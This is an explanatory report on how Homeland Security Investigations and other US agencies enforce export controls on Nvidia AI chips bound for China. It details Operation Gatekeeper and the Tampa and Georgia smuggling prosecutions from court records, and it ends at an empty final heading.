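# Homeland Security Investigations and the enforcement of AI chip export controls

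## What can Homeland Security Investigations do about illegal chip exports?

Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) is the criminal investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the US Department of Homeland Security. Its agents investigate crimes that cross the US border, including drug and human trafficking, money laundering, and the unauthorized export of weapons and sensitive technology. Since October 2022, that technology has included the most powerful graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. The US government restricts their sale to China, which has led to smuggling that HSI and several other agencies investigate. Another agency writes the chip rules and issues licences, but HSI has customs powers and far more agents than that agency.

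ICE has two main divisions. Enforcement and Removal Operations arrests and deports immigrants, while HSI handles criminal investigations, according to a former ICE chief of staff who now criticizes the administration (Houser (2026), in *What Congress Needs to Ask About the Investigations That Went Dark*). In July 2026, CBS News' *FBI shifts immigration agent cases to HSI after recent fatal shootings* (2026) still described HSI as an arm of ICE. HSI had 7,100 special agents in March 2025, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Thousands of agents diverted to Trump immigration crackdown* (2025). An undated government page, *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI)*, lists 6,700 agents among more than 10,000 employees across 200 American cities and 47 countries.

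HSI handles export cases through its Counter-Proliferation Investigations programme. According to ICE's *Counter-Proliferation Investigations*, the programme aims to keep hostile states and criminal networks from acquiring US military equipment, parts for weapons of mass destruction, and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. AI chips are dual-use goods. A support centre in Huntsville, Alabama, provides field agents with leads, casework help and training. Through Project Shield America, agents also visit manufacturers and exporters to explain the export laws and ask for help in stopping illegal purchases. The cases ICE highlights mostly involve arms and military technology, including guns for the Sinaloa cartel, laser welding machines for the Russian nuclear industry, and military drawings sent to China and Turkey. None involves AI chips, though the latest dated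 case is from January 2025.

### The chip rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules and decides who gets a licence. BIS special agent Tyler Fox summarised the chip rules in the affidavit for his *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Benlin Yuan, a technology executive charged in the Operation Gatekeeper investigation. On 7 October 2022, BIS began restricting exports of advanced chips to China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Its stated aim was to limit China's access to computing for military modernisation, nuclear weapons development, intelligence and surveillance. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips very fast, so Nvidia made versions for the Chinese market with slower links. A second rule, released on 25 October 2023 and in force from 17 November, restricted those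 versions too.

The 2023 rule dropped the test of link speed and measures a chip in two ways. Total processing performance is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, can perform 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and 624 × 8 = 4,992. The threshold is 4,800, so the A100 only just crosses it. The later H100 and H200 reach nearly 16,000. The other measure, performance density, divides total processing performance by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. A chip with a total processing performance of only 1,600 still falls under the rule if its density is 5.92 or more. Without that provision a buyer could get round the threshold with a larger number of small, efficient chips. (Fox's affidavit places both thresholds in its account of the 2022 rule, but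 they came in with the 2023 one.)

Anyone sending a chip above either threshold to China or Hong Kong needs an export licence from BIS. The same applies to baseboards, the circuit boards that join several GPUs (usually eight) for use in a server, and to servers built around them. Fox lists the A100, H100 and H200 among the products that required a licence throughout the alleged conspiracy, which began in November 2023. The administration has since allowed the H200 to be exported to China with a licence.

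The licence requirement depends on the chip, the destination and the user, so an exporter could make a forbidden shipment look ordinary by lying about the customer. Goods for a customer in the United States needed no licence and, Fox writes, neither did goods for customers in Taiwan or Thailand. BIS has made such deception harder twice in 2026. On 31 May it confirmed that a sale needs a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, even if the subsidiary taking delivery is elsewhere (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). Officials disputed that there had ever been a gap, but FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, thought there had been one. It pointed out that the guidance let companies keep using chips they had already bought without a licence and did not newly require chip makers to check where their orders end up.

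The second change came on 16 November 2026, in an interim final rule that also covers remote access to supercomputers (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). The rule extends the licence requirement to five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) lists them as Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Fox's affidavit describes chips reaching China through Singapore and Malaysia, a practice known as transshipment, in which goods pass through a third country on the way to their real destination. Under the older rules, the government had to prove that the seller knew the goods would be sent on. If the shipment to the third country also needs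 a licence, the lack of one is already evidence of an offence.

### What prosecutors can charge

The main offence is wilfully exporting a controlled chip without a licence, which carries up to 20 years in prison under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 law behind the export rules. Wilfulness is hard to prove because the government must show that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. ECRA also punishes attempts and conspiracies, so agents can build a case without letting chips leave the country.

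Prosecutors often add a charge under the smuggling statute (18 U.S.C. § 554), which carries up to 10 years in prison. The statute applies to anyone who knowingly sends goods out of the country contrary to any US law or regulation. It also covers anyone who buys, stores, hides or transports the goods before export, knowing where they are to go. A warehouse operator or a straw purchaser (someone who claims to be the real customer while buying for someone else) can therefore be guilty without ever filing an export document.

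A third offence concerns those documents. An exporter must file an electronic export declaration for any goods worth $2,500 or more, and for goods of any value that need a licence. A single data-centre GPU costs many times that, so a smuggler must either file nothing or file a false declaration. Knowingly doing either is a federal crime under 13 U.S.C. § 305, punishable by up to five years in prison.

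HSI can use money laundering law to investigate payments for illegal chip exports. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1956, moving money into or out of the United States to promote smuggling is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, even if the money was obtained legally. The offence covers, for example, a Chinese buyer wiring ordinary company funds to an American intermediary to pay for an illegal export. HSI agents already trace such transfers in drug and fraud cases.

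### Where HSI's powers come from

ICE states that HSI has statutory authority to investigate violations of all US export control laws, including ECRA, but its page cites no section of any statute. ECRA itself puts the Secretary of Commerce in charge of making export rules. HSI's strongest authority comes from much older customs law. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it moved the Customs Service there, and the customs investigators who became part of ICE kept their powers. One provision (19 U.S.C. § 1589a) allows customs officers to carry firearms, serve warrants and make arrests. Another (19 U.S.C. § 1595a) directs the government to seize goods that someone has illegally exported or tried to export.

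The most distinctive of these powers is the border search, which lets a customs officer open outbound cargo at a port or airport without a warrant. To search a warehouse inland, an agent would normally need a judge's approval or the owner's consent. FreightWaves' *ICE hot on export enforcement* lists HSI's other tools as detention and seizure, administrative subpoenas (demands for records that an agency issues without going to a court), undercover operations and informants. Officials detain goods while they check whether the export is lawful, and seize them usually so that the government can keep them through forfeiture.

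HSI shares this work with other agencies. BIS's Office of Export Enforcement has armed agents who run undercover operations and detain cargo, and in the Yuan case BIS detained the GPUs and sent the notice of detention. Prosecutors also need BIS's engineers and licensing records, because someone must testify that a chip required a licence and that nobody had applied for one. Customs and Border Protection, a separate agency in the same department as HSI, inspects cargo and runs the Automated Export System, the database that receives export declarations. The FBI contributes counterintelligence, which is important when investigators suspect that a foreign government is behind the buyer. None of these agencies can bring criminal charges. The Justice Department makes that decision through its regional US attorneys and its National Security Division.

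HSI is useful in a chip case mainly for its access to cargo at the border, its experience with financial investigations and its offices in dozens of countries. It can do little alone about a shipment whose paperwork looks right. A box of GPUs with a false description looks like any other box of electronics, so HSI needs some reason to pick it out for a border search, such as a tip, an odd payment or a name that another agency already knows.

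### Keeping the agencies out of each other's way

Three agencies can open a file on the same smuggler, so one could arrest a suspect whom another is using as a source. President Obama addressed this risk in November 2010 with The White House's *Executive Order 13558*, which aimed to "minimize enforcement conflicts" and created what is now the Export Enforcement Coordination Center. Rusch's *President Obama Signs Executive Order Establishing Export Enforcement Coordination Center* lists seven member departments, including Commerce, Defense and the Treasury, together with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The centre opened on 7 March 2012, according to The Simons Center's *Multi-agency centers improve export control*.

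HSI hosts the centre and supplies its director, with deputies from the FBI and from BIS's enforcement office. According to ICE, 24 agencies have representatives there. The centre's main task is deconfliction. An agency submits the people and companies it is investigating, and the centre compares them with other agencies' cases. If two investigations overlap, the agencies agree to merge them, divide them or leave them to one agency. The centre also connects investigators with licensing officials and the intelligence agencies. The 2010 order also called for government-wide statistics on export enforcement, but there appear to be no current public figures on how many checks the centre makes or how often it finds an overlap.

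The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, by contrast, is meant to produce prosecutions. The Justice and Commerce Departments launched it in February 2023 under the joint leadership of the National Security Division and BIS. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* lists the FBI, HSI and 14 US attorneys' offices in 12 metropolitan regions as participants, so HSI takes part but does not lead. A year later the strike force was adding members. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Enforcement Strike Force Expands* includes supercomputing and artificial intelligence among the technologies the strike force was set up to protect.

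Its status in 2026 is uncertain. Houser's summary of the law enforcement bodies that the administration has closed does not include it, which is weak evidence that it survives. No public record appears to tie either the strike force or the coordination centre to a particular chip case. Fox's affidavit names BIS, HSI and the FBI as the investigating agencies in Gatekeeper and lists no joint body. This is little evidence that the centre was uninvolved, because deconfliction is not done publicly and an affidavit would have no reason to mention it. It is stronger evidence about the strike force, which exists to win prosecutions and so has more reason to publicise them.

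### Money and staff

BIS's enforcement unit is small. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the unit had 299 positions and a budget of $122 million for fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. HSI has more than twenty times as many special agents as the unit has positions. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, called his enforcement staff "overburdened, with more cases and leads than they can handle". A year earlier, *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) put the average workload at 26 cases and another 19 leads per agent.

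BIS's budget has grown from about $191 million in fiscal 2025, judging by the comparison in Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025). In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million of that, or 10.5 percent, as Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported. The administration then asked for $303 million for fiscal 2026, and BIS got $235 million. For fiscal 2027 the administration has asked for $450 million, including money for 290 more enforcement agents, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. Kessler's testimony puts the enforcement unit's share of that request at $301 million, with 669 positions and 65 officials stationed abroad, up from 25. The overseas posts may be the most useful part for chip cases, since somebody has to visit the data centre in Malaysia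 to see whether the servers are there. But Congress may not approve the full request, since it gave BIS much less than the administration asked for in fiscal 2026.

BIS has lost 101 employees since 2024, a fall of 19 percent, according to a Bloomberg analysis summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing*. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), wrote to Kessler that BIS had added no companies since 9 October 2025 to the Entity List, its register of foreign companies that American exporters may not freely supply. It had added 465 entries in 2023. Former officials have also alleged failures to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). Kessler answers critics of his enforcement record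 by pointing to penalties, which rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. However, most of the 2025 sum and the largest settlements since concern big companies that sold chip-making equipment or design software. Such companies have legal departments and reputations to protect, which makes them much easier targets than a front company that can vanish in a week.

The worry at HSI is that immigration enforcement is taking up agents' time. The administration began assigning large numbers of agents to it in early 2025. Houser cites internal ICE figures, obtained by the Cato Institute, according to which nearly 90 percent of HSI agents were supporting deportation work at least part-time in August 2025. Letters from members of Congress give very different headcounts. The letter from Rep. Crow's office gives a figure of over 6,000 HSI personnel. *Congressional Letter on DHS and DOJ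 Mission Focus*, from Rep. Moulton's office, gives more than 12,000, which is above most published figures for HSI's entire workforce. The smaller number is consistent with the 90 percent figure if it counts only agents and not other staff.

"At least part-time" could mean a weekend or a year, so hours are a better measure. The department's inspector general published figures on hours in August 2026, in an audit of HSI's work against fentanyl. HSI's immigration hours rose by more than 1.7 million in fiscal 2025, an increase of over 800 percent, according to News From The States' *Fentanyl seizures plummeted*. At 2,000 working hours a year, that equals about 850 full-time agents, or roughly one in eight of HSI's agents. The share was probably higher at the height of the effort, because the fiscal year began almost four months before the new administration took office. The burden was also very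 uneven, and one office told the auditors that about 99 percent of its work had become immigration work.

Other investigations shrank. HSI opened 24 percent fewer fentanyl cases than in the year before and seized 39 percent less of the drug, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026), which reported on the audit. The New York Times obtained internal data, summarised by Latin Times, showing that HSI's civil immigration arrests rose from about 5,000 to 94,500 while the number of weapons it seized fell by 73 percent.

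The department rejects the conclusion that criminal work has suffered. Its spokeswoman Tricia McLaughlin told The Independent that the Times was "peddling a false narrative", and argued that child exploitation, trafficking, terrorism and smuggling are all connected to illegal immigration. ICE's head, Todd Lyons, told the Senate that HSI's criminal arrests were the highest in its history and that its drug seizures by weight had risen 53 percent. Those arrests did rise 41 percent, to more than 46,000, but about 12,000 of them had no crime type recorded, and indictments stayed flat. ICE accepted the fentanyl audit's recommendations, and a spokesperson said that HSI had started an action plan in fiscal 2026 to set goals and track its results.

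None of these figures covers export investigations. The inspector general looked at fentanyl, and the published internal data do not list counter-proliferation work separately. Houser argues that long, complex cases are the first to be dropped when an administration reassigns agents, because their results are hard to count. Chip cases fit this description, since they can take months of work on shipping records and bank transfers and produce only a handful of defendants. However, in the late spring of 2025, well into the reassignments, the trade lawyer Clinton Yu said that his clients were still getting export-control inquiries from the Department of Homeland Security and that he had not seen a slowdown, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Agencies Still Issuing Subpoenas Despite Employee Departures, Lawyer Says* (2025). HSI agents also worked on Gatekeeper and on a chip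 case in Tampa that year. The export programme therefore continued in some form, but nobody outside the department can measure how much. In December 2025 House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2025) asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to find out how much time HSI's agents were still spending on criminal investigations.

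## What did Operation Gatekeeper uncover, and what was HSI's part in it?

Operation Gatekeeper was an investigation into a network that bought Nvidia GPUs in the United States and sent them to China under false descriptions. Federal prosecutors in Houston announced it on 8 December 2025, just as President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China, according to Axios' *DOJ* (2025). A Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, had already pleaded guilty. Prosecutors have also charged Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who deny the charges. HSI was one of three investigating agencies, but BIS took nearly all the actions that the court papers attribute to a specific agency.

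Hsu's plea agreement is the main source for his part of the story. The allegations against the other two come from affidavits by BIS agents, Fox in Yuan's case and Christopher O'Neill in Gong's. Both agents wrote to persuade a judge that there was probable cause, so their affidavits give only the government's side. The affidavits do not name the companies, but The Wire China, a news magazine that covers China's economy, identified most of them from later court documents and company records.

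### Hsu's purchases

Hsu, a naturalised US citizen who lives near Houston, founded the company Hao Global in November 2014. It did nothing until October 2024, when it began buying advanced chips while operating from a vacant office suite, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. It bought them from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina that also sells data-centre equipment containing Nvidia chips.

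The first order was for 60 H100 baseboards, at $10.8 million in total. Each holds eight GPUs, so Hsu was buying 480 GPUs at $22,500 apiece. He told Lenovo's compliance staff that they were for an American customer, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. He had also acknowledged in writing that such products could not leave the United States without a licence. On 12 November 2024 he travelled to North Carolina to inspect the goods, and then sent shipping papers that described them as "Computer Servers". A courier took the goods to New York and flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

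The buyer behind the second order was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid Lenovo a $1.5 million deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, which held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user.

On paper, Wang Lei owns Fortune Global, but The Wire China found signs that a Shenzhen logistics company, Shengda Global Service Technology, controls it. Someone had registered Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address, and one of its suppliers described Fortune Global in regulatory filings as a Shengda subsidiary. Shengda did not reply to the magazine's questions. Soon afterwards, Fortune Global's website and Shengda's English website went offline.

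Hsu and Lenovo split the second order into three parts, starting with 32 baseboards. BIS agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta on 24 February 2025, before it could leave the country. Covering Katy News reports that the shipment held 32 chips, but it probably meant the 32 baseboards, which would carry 256 chips. Hao Global still arranged on 14 March to collect more GPUs from Lenovo's distribution centre, and these went to a warehouse in New York.

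Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. The company told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances, and that it had cooperated fully with the authorities. That description fits the first order better than the second, whose stated end user was in Thailand. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have checked its customer more carefully. A company with no trading history that suddenly wanted millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips was an obvious one to visit, and a visit would have revealed an empty office. It is not publicly known whether Lenovo had heard about the Atlanta detention when it released more GPUs in March.

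### Relabelling in New Jersey

The New York warehouse belonged to an American logistics company working for a Chinese one. In its orders, the Chinese company gave the number, weight and dimensions of the pallets, but not their contents. After each delivery, it sent "engineers", supposedly to test the goods. The American company later began using a warehouse in Secaucus, New Jersey, because of a dispute over prices.

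According to O'Neill, Gong hired the engineers to hide what the goods were. Gong, a Chinese citizen living in Brooklyn, once worked as an engineer at IBM and owns BeiBei Business Tech, which provides IT services to internet cafes, supermarkets and karaoke businesses. He allegedly gave instructions in a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". On 29 April 2025 he told its members to expect 60 units, apparently baseboards, and that evening someone reported that all 60 were done. Another member wanted exact measurements so that one new label would cover the barcode and another would cover the Nvidia trademark. The new labels carried the brand name "SANDKYAN", which agents could not trace to any existing brand.

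The export declarations also disguised the goods. From 12 March to at least 13 May 2025, a New York shipping company declared them as "adapter group", "adapter module" or "adapter board", bound for an air freight facility near Toronto airport. It stated that they needed no licence and left the export classification blank. The supposed American exporter was a Colorado company whose address was a co-working space where nobody had heard of it. One set of shipping documents from March shows 23 "Sandkyan" items going to the Hong Kong logistics company. O'Neill infers from the matching false descriptions that these were GPUs, but no agent had opened the boxes. Agents looked up the declarations only in May, and neither affidavit mentions any earlier concern about them.

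The evidence of what Gong knew is weaker than the evidence of what he did. One of the engineers told agents that Gong had never explained the relabelling, though the engineer suspected that "it was not a good thing". The engineer also had a reason to please the government, which had arrested him for entering the country illegally from Mexico. The prosecution has better evidence in Gong's membership of a second chat, whose name combined the Hong Kong company's name with "New York Equipment Label Changing Service". This links him to the foreign customer but does not prove that he knew about the licence rules.

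### The undercover operation

On 10 May 2025 agents interviewed a representative of the American logistics company and learned that 14 pallets were in the New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on the way. It is unclear whether the representative had contacted the agents first. Grunewald told The Wire China that someone had reported the scheme "out of the goodness of their heart", but the magazine could not establish who.

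A Mandarin-speaking undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse on 12 May. He watched two engineers cover Nvidia labels and asked why they were doing it. One said it was for "export purposes", then said they should not discuss it. The agent returned the next day with another BIS agent and found that all the pallets from the day before now had SANDKYAN labels. New stickers on the boxes read "Adapter Group" and "Made in Taiwan". BIS then moved all the GPUs to a government-controlled warehouse.

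The agents did not announce what they had done, and the people waiting for the goods thought the undercover agent had stolen them. Members of the second chat asked an engineer to find surveillance footage and the trucks' number plates. On 20 May a man began negotiating with the undercover agent through an encrypted messaging app. They agreed on $1 million for the release of the goods, payable to a Houston bank account the government had set up. The man asked for a fictitious invoice to justify the payment and insisted on an inspection before any money moved.

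Yuan allegedly organised that inspection. He is a Canadian citizen who runs Asiacom Americas, a data-centre services company in Virginia. Its parent company in Beijing works for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, among others. On 21 May a senior employee of the parent company invited him to a group chat about recovering the goods. Another described the Hong Kong logistics company as a "best friend" of the parent company. Yuan supplied the names of six inspectors, at least four of them employees of Asiacom Americas. According to Fox, a member of the chat asked Yuan to make sure that the inspectors did not mention China or the goods' destination, and he answered "Alright".

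The inspectors came on 27 May and opened every box while undercover agents watched. Their inventory listed 91 H200 baseboards, 43 A100 modules, 14 cards, 2 whole servers and 29 motherboards. BIS later described the goods differently, but its numbers matched: 91 H200 baseboards, 43 other baseboards (20 of them identifiable as A100s), 14 boxes of H200s and 31 servers. Whoever wrote the inventory therefore knew precisely what was in the warehouse. The 91 H200 baseboards alone carried 728 GPUs.

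The $1 million arrived after the inspection. The undercover agent said it was too late in the day to load, so three trucks came the next morning. BIS agents also arrived and openly detained the goods, which were worth about $30.3 million. One member of the group chat told the others to dissolve it and "delete everyone".

### The alleged cover story

A lawyer had been waiting outside the warehouse and said he represented a second Colorado company. On 3 June BIS sent him a detention notice. Yuan and two senior employees of the Beijing parent then discussed how to get the goods back. They considered paperwork in which a Singapore company bought the equipment and sold it to the Colorado company, which leased it to Asiacom Americas.

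On 6 June, one of the employees circulated a document listing the difficulties. The Colorado company was a shell that would not survive close scrutiny by BIS, though a simple website might help. Contracts and invoices for the invented transactions did not exist and would have to be filled in. The warehouse also held 100 H200 cards that belonged to another owner, and nobody could explain them. Finally, the invented route might itself break US export rules.

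Yuan's messages are more ambiguous. On 28 May he wrote that they needed to work out an answer quickly "(based on the facts)". On 7 June he warned that the dates on some documents were wrong and that manipulating them would be "quite obvious". Fox takes this to mean Yuan saw that the documents plainly contradicted the claim that his company was the customer. A defence lawyer could argue that he was trying to talk his colleagues out of the manipulation. The timing may also help Yuan, because Fox alleges that he joined the conspiracy on or about 21 May, when the government had already held the New Jersey goods for more than a week. That is no defence to a conspiracy charge, but it means that he cannot have helped to ship those chips.

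The evidence about a second batch is more direct because an employee of Asiacom Americas was secretly helping the agents. The company stored this batch, 85 A100s worth about $663,000, at its Virginia offices. A member of the network told the employee to replace the Nvidia labels with false ones. Yuan allegedly let him remove the Nvidia labels but did not want the false ones applied, for fear of problems. The employee gave agents the old labels and a photograph of the shipping document.

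Agents followed the chips to another New Jersey warehouse, where staff said they handled only imports. The boxes now carried labels for "contactor controllers", and the packing slip named a German company as the buyer. An employee of the Shenzhen company had registered the German company using his Chinese passport. After the agents' visit, the paperwork changed to show the chips flying to Taiwan instead. BIS detained the chips on 6 June, two days before the flight.

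### How the amounts fit together

Press accounts of the case mix up several sums. For example, the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* gives $160 million as the total for actual and attempted exports, but CyberScoop wrote that Hao Global had sold that amount of chips to Chinese businesses.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
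| $160.8 million | Chips that Hao Global bought or tried to buy, more than 7,000 GPUs | Covering Katy News; CyberScoop for the number of GPUs |
| At least $60 million | Hao Global's purchases from Lenovo | Fox; O'Neill |
| $53 million | What Hao Global paid | Covering Katy News |
| Over $50 million | Transfers from China to Hsu and Hao Global | U.S. Department of Justice |
| About $30.3 million | Goods that BIS detained at the New Jersey inspection | Fox |
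| Over $50 million | All goods and cash seized in the investigation | U.S. Department of Justice |

The first four figures describe Hsu's business. His two known orders come to $66.4 million, and little is public about the other $94 million or so. He paid for only about a third of what he ordered, so most of the chips probably never left Lenovo. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, which is plausible because the $53 million he paid, less roughly $6 million for 32 baseboards stopped in Atlanta, leaves $47 million. The gap between the $53 million paid and the $60 million in purchases may reflect unpaid invoices, but no public document explains it. Texas Scorecard's *Feds Uncover Houston Operation Moving Advanced AI Technology to China* puts the number of GPUs in the tens of thousands, which is far too high, since $160.8 million buys roughly 7,000 at about $23,000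 each.

The New Jersey goods should not be subtracted from Hsu's total, because at least some came from elsewhere. Two shipping documents in the warehouse listed a Massachusetts retailer as the seller. The New Jersey goods, the 85 A100s, the $1 million payment and the Atlanta shipment add up to about $38 million, which leaves at least $12 million of the announced seizure total unexplained.

### Charges and current status

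Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and to an offence involving false export declarations. The second charge has nothing to do with leaking secrets, although KEDT (2025), a Texas public radio station, called it "unlawful export of information". Hsu faces up to ten years in prison for smuggling and five for the declarations. The company faces probation and a fine of up to twice its gross gain. Hsu agreed to cooperate, which could reduce his sentence, and remained free on bond.

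The court set his sentencing for 18 February 2026, but there appears to be no public report of a sentence. Courts often postpone sentencing a cooperating defendant until he has testified against others, which may have happened here.

KEDT described Hsu's prosecution as a "purported first-of-its-kind case". He pleaded guilty under statutes that apply to any kind of goods, so whether it was the first of its kind depends on which earlier cases count as similar.

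Agents arrested Yuan on 28 November 2025 and Gong on 3 December. Yuan faces up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for conspiring to violate ECRA. Gong faces up to 10 years for conspiring to smuggle goods, a charge that does not require prosecutors to prove that he wilfully broke the licensing rules. Both men have pleaded not guilty. They were in custody when prosecutors announced the case.

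In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt postponed the trial in a Houston chip smuggling case that is almost certainly theirs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). There appears to be no public report of a verdict since then. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* still described the Houston relabelling as an allegation. It also mentioned a ruling that excluded key evidence in one of the five cases but did not identify the case.

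US Attorney Nicholas Ganjei told reporters in December 2025 that "this is just the beginning of Operation Gatekeeper," according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). A year later there are no public reports of further arrests or new charges in the case. Several of the other people in the affidavits work for companies in China and Hong Kong, and at least two appear to live in China, where American agents cannot arrest them.

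### HSI's part

The Justice Department named HSI's Dallas office as an investigator, alongside BIS's Dallas office and the FBI's offices in New York and Washington. Prosecutors in Houston also credited these offices with having "conducted the investigation" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*). HSI special agent Jeff Rich is on the list of participants for the press conference (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, *Operation Gatekeeper*, 2025). He was the most junior of the three agencies' representatives, as BIS sent the head of its Dallas office and the FBI the head of its New York office. HSI may have played a smaller role, or its senior officials may just have been busy that day.

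The affidavits point more clearly to BIS as the lead agency. BIS agents swore both, and BIS detained the goods in Atlanta and New Jersey. The undercover agent also seems to have belonged to BIS, since Fox refers to him "and another BIS agent". Fox lists HSI among his sources of information but does not specify what it contributed.

After the goods disappeared on 28 May, Yuan and a colleague discussed what to do if "DHS", the Department of Homeland Security, contacted them. Fox understood this to mean they thought DHS had taken the equipment, but another message that day correctly named the Commerce Department.

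HSI may have done more than the papers show. The affidavits do not identify the agency that traced payments from China through front companies, or the one that arrested the engineer for entering the country illegally. Both tasks are ordinary work for HSI.

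## Which other chip smuggling cases has HSI investigated, and how much of the trade do such cases reach?

The Justice Department has credited HSI in two chip cases besides Gatekeeper, one in Tampa and one in Georgia. In the Tampa case, it listed HSI first among the investigating agencies, ahead of BIS and the Defense Criminal Investigative Service (DCIS), which works for the Defense Department's inspector general. HSI may therefore have led that investigation, but prosecutors have not said what each agency did.

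### The Tampa case

On 19 November 2025, agents arrested four people in Florida, Alabama and California for allegedly sending Nvidia GPUs to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The alleged conspiracy began in September 2023, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Defendants Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li controlled Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled a property deal. They allegedly used it to buy the chips and export them with false paperwork and fake contracts. Brian Raymond allegedly supplied GPUs through his electronics company in Alabama. Prosecutors also charged Jing Chen, a Chinese citizen living in Tampa on a student visa, but their announcement does not describe his role.

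Prosecutors allege four exports. The first two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. The government is seeking forfeiture of the H200s. The announcement doesn't mention forfeiture of the supercomputers, so agents may have blocked that sale before the defendants had the machines.

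The defendants allegedly received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, which makes this a small case. The 85 A100s that BIS detained in Gatekeeper were worth about $7,800 each. At that price, 400 A100s would cost $3.1 million, so the transfers could have paid for them but not for ten supercomputers as well.

Most of the charges against Ho and Raymond are for money laundering. Ho faces nine counts of laundering, four of violating ECRA and three of smuggling. Raymond faces seven counts of laundering, two of violating ECRA and one of smuggling. All four defendants are also charged with conspiracy under both ECRA and the laundering law. HSI specialises in tracing payments from abroad, so the laundering counts may reflect its work.

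Export controls rely on sellers to question their customers, and this check fails if the seller is in on the scheme, as Raymond allegedly was. Prosecutors describe him as the sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs, and his LinkedIn profile called his company, Bitworks, a certified Nvidia cloud partner, according to Fortune (2025). Raymond also listed himself as chief technology officer of Corvex, an AI cloud company in Virginia. Corvex said it had no part in the alleged conduct and had withdrawn a job offer to him, according to 256 Today's *Huntsville man arrested in scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*.

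There appears to be no public report of a plea, verdict or sentence for any of the four. EconoTimes reported guilty pleas and judgments across five chip cases, including Tampa, in December 2026, but did not match all of them to defendants, so one could belong to this case.

### The Georgia case

HSI also worked on a case in which the sellers never delivered the chips. In March 2026, prosecutors in Atlanta charged Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York State and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring*, the three began trying in May 2023 to buy servers for China in the name of Thai companies.

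In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company. Of these, 600 contained controlled chips, and he signed a certificate that they were not going to China. In January 2024 he paid over $20 million of the price and asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email discussion about a compliance review. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was on the email. The chip maker then could not verify the Thai customer, and the sale fell through. In April 2024 English ordered 500 servers for a different Thai company, but that attempt also failed.

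The defendants' messages give prosecutors strong evidence of wilfulness. Kelly drafted a message to possible partners that described China as a banned destination with lucrative customers. Zheng told him to remove every mention of China because it would draw the government's attention to an embargo violation. He also assured Kelly that nobody could use mere talk as evidence against them, which was wrong because ECRA also covers conspiracies.

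The Justice Department listed HSI third of four agencies, after BIS and DCIS and before the FBI. Steven Schrank, who runs HSI in Georgia and Alabama, credited cooperation with industry and foreign counterparts. This suggests that the seller or the chip maker helped the investigators, though it is not clear whether either reported the orders. If one reported them when they were placed, the arrests came about two years later.

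### Cases in Los Angeles and New York

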